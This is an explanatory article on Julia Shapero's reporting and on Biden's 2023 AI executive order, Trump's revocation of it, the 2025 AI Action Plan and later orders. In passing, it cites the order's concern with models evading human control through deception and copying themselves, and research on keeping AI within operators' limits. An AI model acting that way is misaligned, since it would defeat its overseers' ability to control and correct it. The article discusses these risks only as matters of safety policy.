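# Julia Shapero's Reporting on Biden's and Trump's AI Executive Actions

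## Shapero's beat and Biden's 2023 AI order

Julia Shapero is a business and technology reporter for The Hill, a Washington newspaper that covers national politics. In her staff profile, she says she covers where technology and cryptocurrency meet politics, including AI, social media, antitrust lawsuits and crypto regulation. She also writes The Hill's Technology newsletter. She previously covered breaking news for The Hill and Axios. She studied political science at UCLA and earned a master's degree in journalism at Northwestern University, where she covered Congress and elections for several outlets, including USA Today. Besides AI, she wrote about donors to President Trump's ballroom, a lawsuit over H-1B work visas and a House panel's interest in the makers of chip-making tools over a few weeks in autumn 2025.

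Shapero's beat covers a period when presidential policy on AI changed sharply. Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his White House published an AI Action Plan that July. Biden's order covered a good deal besides safety, so the convenient label "from safety to competitiveness" may not fit the change.

### What an executive order can do

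An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies, based on powers the president already holds under the Constitution or an act of Congress. A president can use one to assign agencies work, set deadlines, direct how they use their existing authority, and make rules for the government's own conduct and purchasing, but not to pass a statute or appropriate money. A later president can revoke it without Congress.

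The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) reflects these limits. Its closing section makes every task subject to existing law and available funds, and gives private parties no right to enforce the order in court. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, which a president does not direct in the same way as a cabinet department. The order therefore uses "shall" for the Secretary of Commerce, while the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission are only "encouraged" to consider acting.

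Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said in an Associated Press story carried by News 12 that the administration was using "the levers it can control", meaning guidance, standards and the government's own use of AI. It relied on these because Congress was still in the early stages of debate, while the European Union was close to passing a broad AI law. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) likewise described the order as broad but limited by gaps in federal law.

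### The duty to report

In section 4.2 of the order, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to require reports directly from private companies, on the ground that the country needed a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring them. People associate the 1950 law mostly with wartime. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* notes that the government also used it early in the COVID pandemic to increase supplies of N95 respirators.

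The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) and works across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

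Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how it guarded them, and the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

Companies would begin reporting after 90 days, but official guidance on red-teaming was not due for 270. Until then, Biden asked them for the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

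Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information, a narrower duty than some coverage suggested. It did not require red-team tests, set a minimum score for models or allow officials to block a release. Scientific American reported that developers would have to share their data before releasing a model, but the text does not require this. It calls for information "on an ongoing basis", including information about planned training runs, so much of it would have reached the government before a release anyway.

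Biden left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update them regularly, but he set interim thresholds. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

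The two main numbers fit together, as a short calculation shows:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

A cluster exactly at its reporting threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would bring a model to the model threshold in about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their peak, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth the size would not have had to be reported, but its owner could still have crossed the model threshold by training for about 116 days at peak. The full-size cluster would reach the much lower biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes.

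These figures measure computing power, which is a rough proxy for danger. Under the interim rule, companies had to report a harmless model trained with just over 10^26 operations but not a more capable one trained with just under that number. The measure is useful because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. He relied on a different statute for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) begins its legal summary with the demands on large developers and cloud providers, ahead of the order's many instructions to agencies.

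The Department of Commerce used the reporting power, and later said that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. In September 2024, after a pilot survey of developers, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation with similar reporting requirements. The Hill's *US proposes reporting mandates for AI developers, cloud providers* described a requirement for developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report on their development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming.

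### Standards, rights, workers and competition

Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Within 270 days NIST had to extend its existing AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also had to add AI to its guidance on secure software, begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and write the red-teaming guidelines that the reporting duty relied on. Section 4.1 gives NIST no power to certify AI tools, although The Markup wrote that it would certify and test them. NIST's guidelines were to promote "consensus industry standards", which companies adopt by choice unless another rule makes them binding.

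At Biden's direction, the Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute, which the order does not mention, and placed it inside NIST. The institute became the government's main point of contact for testing advanced models, and by the time of the proposed regulation, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it study their models, according to The Hill.

Biden's order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The White House science office had to design a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Biden could influence private conduct this way without a new law because the government was funding the research.

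The civil rights section dealt with familiar harms. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software could violate fair housing law, and the Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in automated hiring. Biden also wanted guidance on when applicants for food assistance and other Agriculture Department benefits could appeal an automated decision to a human.

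The order called for a report on AI's effects on the labor market and another on whether federal programs could support workers displaced by AI. It also required the Labor Department to write best practices for employers and make clear that companies that use AI to monitor employees must still pay them for every hour worked.

Besides addressing safety, the order promoted AI research. In section 5, Biden sought faster visas for AI specialists, at least four new national AI research institutes on top of the existing 25, and a program to train 500 more researchers by 2025. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers. One of the order's eight guiding principles was that responsible innovation would "allow the United States to lead in AI".

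In this section, "competition" referred mostly to competition between American companies, a separate aim from national competitiveness. Agencies were to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals, and the Small Business Administration was to help small firms adopt AI.

### Reception

At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a duty to protect the public from AI's potential harms while ensuring that everyone could enjoy its benefits, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). The academics who spoke to Scientific American mostly welcomed the order but also saw gaps in it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it "really, really big" but noticed nothing in it that specifically protected biometric data such as face scans. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University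 wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms. Jennifer King of Stanford worried about military uses and surveillance, and wanted Congress to legislate for the private sector.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, doubted that agencies could carry out the whole order. He had tracked earlier executive orders on AI and could verify that agencies had completed fewer than half of the actions in them. He also thought that some tasks were beyond the available technology, such as the requirement that the Commerce Department identify good methods for labeling AI-generated content when no robust method existed.

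A year later, the White House reported in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all, on schedule. The reported record was much better than Ho had feared, but it was the administration's own count, published days before a presidential election, and many of the actions consisted of issuing a report or guidance. It therefore addresses Ho's worry about deadlines better than Ajunwa's about enforcement.

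Opposition to the order began the day it was signed. The Washington Times (2023) reported that technology companies and free-market advocates thought it could smother innovation and hold the United States back in the global AI race. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, was among the critics. In January 2025, it still complained of earlier orders that had "restricted AI development" in *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, its response to a later Biden order on AI infrastructure. Many people also criticized the order's legal basis for making companies share test results, the Defense Production Act, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness*.

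The charge that Biden's order smothered innovation looks overstated given its binding text. The main new burden on AI developers was paperwork, and the 10^26 threshold limited it to the largest training runs. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) judged that the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector.

The critics had a stronger case that the order was a step toward regulation. Biden told officials to work toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and he encouraged independent regulators to consider new rules. Rudin agreed, calling the order a "big lead-in to regulation", but unlike NetChoice, she supported it.

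By mid-2024 the dispute had reached the Republican platform. As quoted in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections*, the platform pledged to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That accusation was probably more about the order's civil rights and labor sections than its provisions for reports on training runs.

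### Shapero's coverage and the reading of news stories

No story on the order under Shapero's byline from October 2023 to the end of 2024 is available to read, so none of the views above should be taken as hers. The Hill's story on the proposed reporting rule may be by someone else, since its archived version has no byline and Shapero had colleagues on the beat. One was Miranda Nazzaro, who covered AI for The Hill and co-wrote the Technology newsletter before leaving for another outlet and later returning (Roush, 2026, *The Hill hires Nazzaro as senior tech reporter*).

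That unsigned story is still a useful example of framing, which means what a news story puts first, whom it quotes and what it presents as being at stake. The Hill opened with the government's wish to evaluate the safety and defense capabilities of AI. It quoted only the Commerce Department and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the dangers it named were cyberattacks, weapons and foreign adversaries. The Washington Times, reporting on the 2023 order, had opened with industry's objections and presented America's place in the AI race as being at stake.

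A story's text is better evidence of a reporter's framing than the headline, which an editor may have written. Where only the headline and opening line of a Shapero story survive, they show what she covered and how she began, but not whom she quoted later or how much space she gave each side.

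## Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden actions. On January 23 he signed a second order, which set a new AI policy and started a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump's two orders are easy to confuse, partly because the second, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), says in its opening that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". However, its operative sections revoke nothing by name and refer to Biden's order as already revoked.

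### Biden's last week

The Biden administration took three more AI actions in its final week, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). On Monday, January 13, it announced a rule limiting exports of AI chips and models to certain countries. The next day Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure, and he later signed one on cybersecurity.

Under the infrastructure order, the Defense and Energy departments could lease federal land to companies for data centers, and the Energy Department would help connect them to the electric grid. Axios (2025) reported that a senior official expected the agencies to identify at least three sites within a couple of months. Parvini (2025) of the Associated Press called the order ambitious and noted that it combined faster construction with requirements and safeguards. In his statement on the order (White House, 2025), Biden promised some of the new capacity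 to small businesses and startups and said the partnership with industry would ensure the country "will continue to lead the age of AI".

The cybersecurity order also had an AI section, which set up research programs on using AI to defend critical infrastructure and on designing secure AI systems. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the order's statement that the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI".

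By his last week, Biden was putting much of his effort into building AI quickly and staying ahead of other countries. Mintz thought it was unclear whether Trump would keep these measures, since Trump had previously supported both chip export controls and investment in data centers.

### January 20: the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". He signed it hours after his inauguration, and it canceled nearly 80 actions in all, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025). Trump also gave two of his policy advisers 45 days to recommend more Biden orders and memoranda to rescind, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

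Trump's revocation canceled the whole order, removing the instructions that promoted AI along with those meant to make it safer. It ended the visa and research provisions and the push for government agencies to use AI. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) lists the end of that push among the revocation's main effects.

Trump did not say that day what would replace the order. Wiley looked for clues in the two AI orders from Trump's first term, which aimed to keep the United States in the lead and to promote "trustworthy" AI in the federal government. Trump had used them to tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead work on technical standards, and the White House budget office to consider ways to lower barriers to AI. His first-term policy made far fewer demands on companies than Biden's.

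### January 23: the replacement order

The second order is less than two pages long. Its policy section is a single sentence, which commits the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. The word "safe" appears only where the order cites the title of Biden's order. Trump also wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not define either term or say how to test systems for them.

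Trump gave his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency 180 days, until July 22, to write an action plan for carrying out the policy. The special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. Trump's choice for science adviser was Michael Kratsios, a managing director of Scale AI who had been chief technology officer in the first Trump White House, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*.

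The same three officials had to start reviewing the old order's results at once. On January 20 nobody had told agencies what to do with the work they had already finished, and the second order cleared this up, as Mintz (2025) noted in an alert the following day. The procedure had several steps:

1. The three officials, working with agency heads, would review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order.
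2. They would pick out any that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it.
3. Agency heads would suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where this was appropriate and lawful.
4. If an agency could not finish the job immediately, it would grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed until it could.

The last step matters because canceling a formal regulation can take months or years. The agency usually has to publish a proposal and take comments first. Exemptions would give companies relief in the meantime, but only where a rule already provided for them.

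Axios (2025) summarized this as an instruction to "immediately review and freeze any policies" that came from Biden's order. That overstates the text, in which only the review was immediate and general, and an action that passed it could stay. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) more accurately described a process for revoking actions taken under the earlier order.

Trump dealt separately with two 2024 memorandums from the budget office, giving its director 60 days to revise them "as necessary" to fit the new policy. One covered how agencies should evaluate and monitor the AI they use, and the other covered how they should buy it. A day earlier, Wiley had wondered whether he would revoke both outright.

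### What ended and what lasted

The clearest loss was the reporting duty for developers of the most powerful models. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements. Biden had set the interim computing thresholds in the order itself, so the revocation ended them too. The reporting regulation that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 could not replace the duty, because a proposed regulation is not binding until it is final. The Defense Production Act, which authorized the duty, was still law, and Trump or a later president could have used it again.

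Most of the order's other products were harder to undo because revoking the order did not erase work that agencies had already completed. By the Biden administration's count, only a few tasks with 2025 deadlines remained. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace them.

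The AI Safety Institute also remained formally in place that week, because the order's text had not created it. Frazier's article does describe the revocation as reversing Biden's creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. The institute lost a presidential mandate for the work around it, and it was likely to get less support from a White House that had just made dominance its stated goal.

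Several of Biden's other AI measures were not part of the 2023 order. The consultancy DGA Group (2025) noted that Trump left in place a national security memorandum on AI from late 2024. Wiley found that the January 2025 orders on infrastructure and cybersecurity also remained in place. Trump did not revoke the infrastructure order until July, when he replaced it with his own order, which also promoted building data centers. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that Biden's version would have burdened construction on federal land with diversity and climate requirements.

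Neither order could change laws passed by Congress. For instance, a landlord who used tenant-screening software still had to obey fair housing law, whatever happened to the housing department's guidance on the subject.

### The case for revocation

Trump's supporters argued that the United States leads in AI because its companies are free to innovate, and that Biden had hindered them. Republicans made this case in their 2024 platform, and Trump repeated it in the January 23 order, attributing American leadership to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit". He called the old policies "barriers to American AI innovation" but did not name a specific one.

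Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the defeat of "AI doomers & decels" in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The terms are slang for people who fear an AI catastrophe or want to slow development down. Gourley granted that AI had many problems but thought that most of them "require an ability to innovate faster", which implies that rules slowing developers would also delay solutions.

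Gourley's argument holds only if the order slowed anyone down, and there is little evidence that it did. The revocation probably helped companies more by preventing future rules than by removing existing burdens. The proposed reporting regulation lost its main support, and officials were no longer instructed to work toward mandatory safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Someone who expected those steps to lead to heavy regulation had a good reason to want the order revoked, even if it had done little harm so far.

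### The case against

The revocation mainly deprived the government of information that developers had been required to report. After January 20, it had to rely on what they chose to share, for example under the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only the companies that signed them. The reporting requirement could give officials warning, but it had never let them block a release.

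Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the revoked order more broadly, as an attempt to reduce risks to consumers, workers and national security. It also repeated Scientific American's simplification that developers had to share test results before release.

Another complaint concerns timing, since Trump canceled the old policy before he had written a new one and then allowed six months for the plan. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the January 23 order a "placeholder" in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2025). He said that agencies had already frozen work on the Biden administration's AI policies after the January 20 revocation, so the new instruction "shouldn't come as a surprise".

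If Gastfriend was right, the first order's practical effect went beyond its legal effect. Agencies could lawfully have continued much of the work under their ordinary powers, but officials had little reason to pursue a project the new president had just disowned. That makes his account plausible, though it came from outside the government and named no agency or project. His statement also offered little protest, and his organization took the order as confirmation that Trump's "top priority on AI is out-innovating the rest of the world".

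### Shapero's coverage in January 2025

No Shapero story on the revocation, the replacement order or Biden's last AI actions has turned up, and her available pieces from that month cover other subjects. The available reporting therefore doesn't show whether she saw the revocation as a loss of safety rules, a removal of burdens or both.

Other outlets did choose between those descriptions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press story, began with Trump "repealing former President Joe Biden's guardrails" and called the act symbolic. The Washington Times began with Trump "undoing government-imposed constraints", followed immediately by industry praise and news of a Chinese company's progress. Both words can describe the same rule, but they imply different judgments about its repeal. Axios used neither in its list of the January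 23 order's contents, which began with the demand for AI without ideological bias. It then placed the order in the context of a race among AI companies.

Over the inauguration weekend, Shapero and Nazzaro wrote a newsletter for The Hill about TikTok, which had blocked its American users hours before a law banning the app took effect. By the end of the month they were writing about DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that had released its R1 model the week of the revocation. DeepSeek said R1 performed on par with OpenAI's latest model and had cost only $5.6 million to train.

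*OpenAI investigates DeepSeek data use* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2025) opened the January 29 Technology newsletter with OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had improperly used its models' outputs for distillation, which transfers a large model's knowledge to a smaller one. It quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who promised to work with the government to protect the most capable American models, and Sacks, who claimed "substantial evidence" of distillation. The newsletter did not mention that Sacks was by then one of the three officials reviewing Biden's AI policies.

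The next day, Shapero and Nazzaro (2025), in *Big Tech unfazed by DeepSeek's rise*, led with American executives playing down the threat from DeepSeek. Sam Altman of OpenAI called its impact "wildly overstated", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft stood by their spending. Meta planned to invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in data centers.

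Both newsletters presented AI as a contest between companies and between countries. The people quoted on DeepSeek were company representatives and a White House official, and none represented workers, consumers or safety researchers. That fits the administration's new emphasis, but it is weak evidence of Shapero's outlook, because she shared the byline and DeepSeek would have led most technology newsletters that week after causing technology stocks to fall sharply.

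Shapero's July newsletter on the action plan dealt more directly with the undoing of Biden's policies. It reported that the plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that they did not, in the administration's words, "unduly burden AI innovation" (Shapero, 2025).

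## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the orders that followed

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, one day after the deadline Trump had set in January. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, names its authors as Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. According to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), the public submitted more than 10,000 comments during the drafting.

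Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day, at a summit co-hosted by the *All-In* podcast, where Sacks is a host. In December he signed another, aimed at state AI laws.

### The plan's recommendations

The plan is not binding. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, describes its contents as "Recommended Policy Actions" for agencies to consider. The White House counted more than 90 of them, while another law firm, Akin, counted more than 100 in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Officials had good reason to follow recommendations from the president's staff, and the White House promised action within "weeks and months" in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). But few recommendations came with a deadline, whereas Biden's order specified what agencies "shall" do and by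 when.

The AI Action Plan grouped its recommendations into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, it recommended removing regulations, spreading AI through government and industry, retraining workers, and encouraging open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One measure would have the White House budget office work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) quotes the plan's reasoning that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not explain how an agency could tell a prudent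 law from a burdensome one.

The infrastructure pillar is mostly about data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and the tradespeople needed to build them. It also covers cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure, and the Commerce Department and the national cyber director would help run it.

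In its international pillar, the AI Action Plan proposed selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips away from rivals, above all China. The Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council were to explore location-verification features for chips, which could reveal whether smugglers had moved the chips to a country of concern.

### The three orders of July 23

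The White House's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) applies only to AI that the government buys. Agencies may buy a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers toward dogmas, and Trump counted diversity, equity and inclusion among these. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

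Trump gave examples of the "ideological bias" he had left undefined in January, including an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, after which new contracts would require compliance. A vendor that broke the terms and did not fix the problem could have to pay for taking its model out of service. Vendors could meet the neutrality rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

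The data center order, which replaced Biden's January order on AI infrastructure, speeds up federal permits for AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and for related projects such as power lines. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to find polluted sites that developers could reuse, and to change rules under the Clean Air Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act that slowed construction. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) emphasized the easing of regulations, but the order also instructs the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

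Trump had the Commerce Department create a program to promote exports of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies would propose packages for particular countries, and those that officials selected could receive federal loans or guarantees. The Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it would rescind the chip export limits from Biden's last week in office. Trump kept some export controls, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) says the packages must still comply with them.

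### What the plan dropped and what it kept

Journalists mostly presented the plan as a break with Biden. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, wrote that it deepened the split with the Biden administration's focus on AI safety. According to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025), most of the plan was about accelerating innovation rather than addressing model safety, environmental risks, job loss or the concentration of wealth.

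The AI Action Plan broke most clearly with Biden's approach in its treatment of social harms. It called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It included no counterpart to Biden's work on discrimination in sentencing, housing and hiring. It also proposed a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden.

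The two policies have much more in common on catastrophic risks. The plan gave a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June. The center would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These were also the main dangers in Biden's definition of a reportable model.

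The plan also includes a research program on three problems that safety researchers have long studied. Interpretability is working out why a model produces a particular output, control is keeping a system within the limits its operators set, and robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would lead the program with the center and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason was that officials cannot easily rely on a system in defense, or where lives are at stake, if they cannot predict its behavior. Safety research appears here as a way to get AI into use, which helps explain why a plan about speed includes it.

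The AI Action Plan was stricter on biosecurity than Biden's order. It kept his grant condition on synthetic DNA and added that the government should enforce the screening of DNA orders instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also kept his National AI Research Resource and proposed federal money for retraining workers displaced by AI.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities, so Axios somewhat overstated the conflict between innovation and model safety. However, these priorities account for only a handful of the plan's more than 90 recommendations, and the evaluations depended on companies' cooperation, as they had under Biden. The plan did not restore Biden's reporting requirement.

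### Praise and objections

Technology companies praised the plan. The day after its release, the White House collected their statements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), which quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia: "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, supported the plan in Defense One (2025) because he agreed with its premise that national security and prosperity now depended on leadership in AI.

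An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) noted that many of the plan's ideas came from technology lobbyists and the Silicon Valley investors who backed Trump's campaign. The consumer group Public Citizen called the plan a "corporate giveaway", according to Steakin (2025) in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that the review of trade commission cases put business interests ahead of consumers. It joined more than 90 organizations in calling for a "People's AI Action Plan". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025), warned that the pressure on states would stifle local efforts to protect people from biased systems in hiring, health care and policing.

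The administration usually answered that other countries would not wait. "We cannot afford to go down Europe's innovation-killing regulatory path," Kratsios said. The research group AI Now complained that officials met every worry about jobs or the environment with "what about China?" The complaint has some force. A race with China is a reason to avoid needless delay, but it does not show which rules are needless. A rule against biased hiring software, for example, may place almost no burden on a frontier developer.

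The "woke AI" order drew a different objection. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argued that the administration was letting companies write their own rules while imposing ideological expectations that threatened free speech. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order unconstitutional and urged companies to reject it. Trump defended it in the order itself, writing that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but may choose what it buys. That distinction is reasonable in law, but in practice a company that sells one model to everybody may change it for everybody to keep its federal contracts.

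*Trump releases his plan to win the 'AI race'* (Shapero, 2025), an item in The Hill's newsletter, quoted only two people, Sacks and Kratsios, both supporters of the plan. It opened with the number of policy actions, moved to Sacks's comments on the race, and then covered deregulation. Shapero distanced herself somewhat from the administration's language, writing of rules that it "deems as 'onerous'". She did not name China or mention the plan's evaluations and safety research. The item was a digest of a longer report on the newspaper's website, so the lack of critics may reflect the format more than her judgment. No story under her byline on the three July orders has turned up.

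### Shapero on California

At the summit, Trump called for a "single federal standard", and News From The States (2025) quoted him as saying, "You can't have three or four states holding you up." Earlier that summer, the Senate had voted 99-1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI regulation that several Republicans had put into Trump's tax and spending bill. Shapero's most detailed story on AI policy that year was about the dispute over state regulation.

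Her September 26 newsletter in The Hill, *California AI efforts run up against GOP's hands-off approach*, shares its text with a longer story there, *'We have no peers'*. Both concern S.B. 53, a California bill that required developers of large frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It was milder than S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024 and which would have pushed developers to test models before release and made them liable for severe harm. S.B. 53 revived part of what Trump had revoked by requiring the largest developers to disclose safety information, this time to the public.

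Shapero described a conflict between states trying to place "guardrails" on AI and Republicans who thought that rules could stifle innovation. Newsom said that California supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, did not want the state to "set the rules for AI across the country", and Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, doubted that a state legislature was the right body to regulate such a powerful technology. Andrew Lokay, an analyst, said that Washington cared because companies might find it simpler to apply California's rules everywhere, which would in effect make them a national standard.

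The longer story shows that industry was divided. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington", while OpenAI warned Newsom that the bill could become as much of an obstacle as the state's environmental review law. Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, said he would have opposed state rules a year earlier but had changed his mind because "the federal government is not taking the lead".

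This newsletter gives substantial space to the case for AI safety, unlike the July one, but politicians and companies make that case, and no consumer advocate or safety researcher is quoted. It mentions the AI race only as background and does not mention China. The race was only part of Shapero's AI coverage that autumn. Her headlines in the following weeks also covered Meta's planned safety features for chatbots and fears of an AI investment bubble. Newsom signed S.B. 53 three days after the newsletter.

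### The December order against state laws

In the autumn, Republican leaders again tried and failed to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed an order to limit those laws as far as he could without Congress. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and he singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers.

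The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, which the task force could use to decide which laws to challenge.

The other route is through federal funding. States with onerous AI laws would lose access to funds from a federal broadband program, worth about $42 billion, that were left over after they had paid for building networks. Agencies would also review their discretionary grants. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that agencies could consider making these grants conditional on a state not enacting AI laws that conflicted with Trump's goals. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received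 the grant.

None of this preempts, or displaces, state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but federal law here means chiefly statutes, treaties and the regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress. A president's instructions to his own officials do not cancel a state statute. Before the signing, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote, "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," in a post quoted by LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

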